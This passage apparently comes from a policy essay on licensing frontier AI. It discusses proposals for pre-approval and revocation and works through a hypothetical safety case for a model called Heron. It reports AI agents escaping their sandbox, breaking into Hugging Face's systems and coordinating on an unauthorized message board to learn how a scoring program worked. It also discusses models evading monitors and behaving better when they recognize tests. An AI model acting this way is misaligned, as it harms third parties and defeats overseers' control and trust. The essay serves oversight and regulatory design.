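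- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before making their models more capable.

Government agencies or licensed private testers would do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they followed all the rules, so official approval would not protect a developer that hid a weakness from the reviewer. Anthropic itself plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days.

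OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not say who would enforce this or what governments would do.

Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. A regulator could not currently rely on this number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come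 from its internal code.

No such law is imminent. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

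### What a regulator could have revoked after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

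METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) counted about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

A regulator that approved only releases would have had no approval to revoke, because these models were in an internal test. It would have needed authority over the test itself, for example by requiring approval for hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. The table shows what evidence existed and how a regulator with that authority might have used it. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from Fortune's reporting.

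| When | Evidence | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees' emails warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Inspect the monitoring and require an independent escape test |
| July 11–13 | The agents' messages and their use of tools | Suspend the exercises, if somebody had noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement of the attack | Order every developer running such exercises to search its records |
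| July 20 | OpenAI's finding that its own agents were probably responsible | Revoke approval for the exercises and restrict similar work |

The emails come from a New York Times investigation, which appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models would be ready on time, and the workers said the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. Emails like these would justify an inspection but probably not revocation. A court that rejected MSHA's smoke tests in Knight Hawk would want proof that the isolation failed, which the regulator could have obtained only by testing the isolation.

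A regulator with authority over every AI laboratory could have ordered them all to search their records after July 16, which might have saved several days. Hugging Face could not search all those records itself.

OpenAI responded with a partial restriction. It stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it then assessed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it said had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. This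 process might have stopped the July attack within about an hour of its first visible sign, but only if the monitor had recognized the sign.

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. The harm was much smaller, but a regulator could have used the incident as evidence that the repaired isolation was still unreliable. OpenAI has since concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access.

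Stopping internal work would have harmed the public very little. Customers could have kept using the models already on sale, and the main downside would have been a delay for OpenAI. A regulator would therefore find it much easier to revoke approval for a test or a training run than for a model that thousands of businesses rely on.

Since there was no approval to revoke, officials had to rely on other laws. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. thezvi reports doubts about whether the First Amendment would allow such an order.

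### One submission from draft to revocation

The following law and its numbers are imaginary. The law requires a developer to get approval before a large training run, before staff use the model for real work, and before outsiders get access. The developer keeps one safety case and extends it at each of these points. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a case by stage, because decisions made early in training affect how safe the model is later.

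A developer wants to train a model called Heron on a million tasks that involve software tools.

| Step | Deadline | Main evidence | Power or sanction | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 90 days before training | The case, its data and a dissent report | Return an incomplete case | Early design notices for British oil platforms; OpenAI's guidelines |
| Challenge | 45 days | Escape tests by evaluators whom the regulator chooses | Refuse, with written reasons | Negotiation over coal mine plans |
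| Conditional approval | Expires after 12 months | The reviewers' reasons and any disagreements among them | Limit the first run to 200,000 tasks | The short first cuts at the Prairie State mine |
| Monitoring | Monthly checks | Records that nobody can alter, planted escapes, reports from staff | Fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover for false or missing records | Observers on fishing boats; the EU's turnover-based fines |
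| Triggering incident | Report within 24 hours | The developer's and the victim's records | Automatic halt to all runs on the same system | The closure trigger in Hawaii |
| Partial restriction | 30 days to revise the case | A replay of the incident with new safeguards | No use of tools and no larger models | The limits on Wells Fargo's growth |
| Revocation | 14 days' notice, while the halt continues | A repeatable test that disproves a central claim | End Heron's training and internal use | Withdrawal of Australian safety cases; the faulty survey in Knight Hawk |

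#### Drafting and challenge

The law's objective is fewer than 0.2 expected undetected escapes per run. The developer estimates that an agent will try to escape in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times in the whole run. It says that the sandbox, the sealed environment in which agents work, will stop 99 percent of these attempts, leaving one expected escape. It also says that its monitor will catch 90 percent of escapes, leaving 0.1 expected undetected escapes.

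According to the dissent report, the two safeguards may not be independent, because an agent skilled enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. The regulator's evaluators test this by deliberately leaving a hole open, and the monitor catches only half of the agents that go through it. The expected number of undetected escapes is then 0.5, so the safety case fails.

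The developer responds by disconnecting the training system from the internet and claims that the sandbox will now stop 99.9 percent of attempts. The expected number of undetected escapes falls to 0.05. To support the 99.9 percent figure with 95 percent confidence, the evaluators need about 3,000 realistic escape attempts without a success, compared with about 300 for the earlier figure. They run 3,000 attempts, and no agent gets out.

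#### Conditional approval and monitoring

The regulator approves the first fifth of the run and decides on the rest after seeing the results. It doesn't promise that its requirements will stay the same, so it can demand more if new evidence appears. Regulators can do this to operators of Australian oil platforms, but not to landowners who hold a habitat permit.

Inspectors read a random 1 percent of the agents' records, which is a weak check on rare events. If the developer missed escape attempts in five of the 200,000 tasks, the inspectors have only about a 5 percent chance of reading any of the five. So they also plant artificial escapes without warning and count how many set off an alarm. Employees can report problems directly to the regulator, as the two at OpenAI could have done under such a law.

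#### The incident and the restriction

In the third month, an agent sends a message to an outside website through a server that stores software for the training system. The monitor raises an alert after 20 minutes, and staff pause the task. Nobody is harmed, but the approval requires a halt after contact with any outside computer, so every run that uses the same server stops. The regulator does not have to prove danger first.

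The developer can still train models without tools and sell its older ones. To end the restriction, it must fix the fault and revise the case. The regulator's evaluators then replay the original task with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI did something similar before it redeployed a model that had misbehaved during internal use. It replayed a small set of those situations, and the new monitor caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged that the actions the monitor missed were of low severity. Under this law, the regulator's evaluators would make that judgment.

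#### Revocation

A replay shows only that the old route is closed, so the evaluators also make 300 new attempts. Three succeed through another shared service. The sandbox therefore stops about 99 percent of attempts, not 99.9 percent, which brings the expected number of undetected escapes back to 0.5. A second team repeats the test and gets a similar result.

The developer has kept every promise in its safety case, but a claim the approval depended on has turned out to be false. The regulator gives notice, considers the developer's reply and revokes approval. It publishes its reasons together with the objections of one evaluator who thought the new attempts were unrealistic. The judge's finding that MSHA had suppressed such disagreement weakened its case against Knight Hawk.

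Heron's training ends, and the developer must keep its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in secure storage. The developer can apply again with a new safety case.

### Limits peculiar to AI

Revocation works on Heron because the developer has the only copy. If a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can download and run them, and a regulator can stop only the company's own use. A regulator should therefore treat approval to publish weights as permanent, and the safety case would have to show that the model is safe even after somebody has removed its safeguards. The regulator could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for six months first, while it can still be withdrawn. This would delay access for outside researchers and small companies that benefit from open models. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which is one reason Anthropic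 gave for postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Tests can also mislead the reviewer, because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks and unrecognized tests, but in only 0.1 percent of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, the evaluators will measure a rate of 0.48 percent, about a quarter of the rate in real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

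OpenAI's guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognize tests and setting levels at which the developer must stop. They also recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions there. A regulator could require both for approval. It could also revoke approval if monitors can no longer follow what a model is doing, without waiting for it to do anything harmful.

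New models may arrive faster than a regulator can review them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that measures AI progress, puts the median time a model led its capabilities index at about seven weeks. The Heron example allows 90 days for drafting and review, nearly twice as long. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

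One remedy is to approve a model with room for small improvements, as Buhl and colleagues' sketch does. The regulator would have to compare each update with the version it originally reviewed. Otherwise a developer could make five updates that each add 9 percent to the total training, and end up with 54 percent more than the regulator approved. Reviewers could also read only the parts of a case that have changed, although a small change in training may undermine an argument in a part they skip.

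The review is meant to cause some delay, and Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days to slow the use of AI to build better AI. But a mandatory delay also holds up useful products and safety improvements, and a country that imposes one alone may lose ground to others. Because of that risk of losing ground, Amodei would combine his rules with stricter controls on chip exports to China.

### Objections to requiring approval

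Buhl and colleagues count the lack of capacity to review safety cases among the main obstacles. If five developers each submit six models a year, and ten specialists spend 45 working days on each model, the regulator needs roughly 60 full-time reviewers, which seems manageable. Hiring them is harder, since the companies want the same people. The regulator could fill the posts by borrowing staff from the companies, but those reviewers may want to return to their old jobs.

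Evaluators who work inside a company also need protection from it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. An outsider cannot easily tell who is right. An evaluator employed by the regulator would at least not depend on the developer for a salary.

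A regulator with few experts may come to rely on the industry's judgment. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could save the regulator a lot of work by developing common tests. It could also favor methods its members already use, and an official without independent evidence would have little basis for rejecting them. Critics who want tougher rules would need access to the safety cases, or at least to detailed summaries, to notice this bias.

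Requiring approval may also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Suppose a safety case costs $20 million to write and defend. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 4 percent for one that earns $500 million. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models would exempt most small developers, and public templates would reduce the cost for the rest. The risk is that companies would just fill in the templates, much as Braithwaite found that mine operators mostly wrote their dust-control plans by filling in a questionnaire.

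Some lawmakers object that approval would permit too much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, because they do not think companies should build systems too powerful for humans to control. If developers must prove that their systems are safe, a careful regulator would also refuse such a system until its developer could do so. A ban and an approval process differ most when a developer submits a persuasive but mistaken case, or when a government under pressure to keep up with a rival country wants the regulator to accept a weak one.
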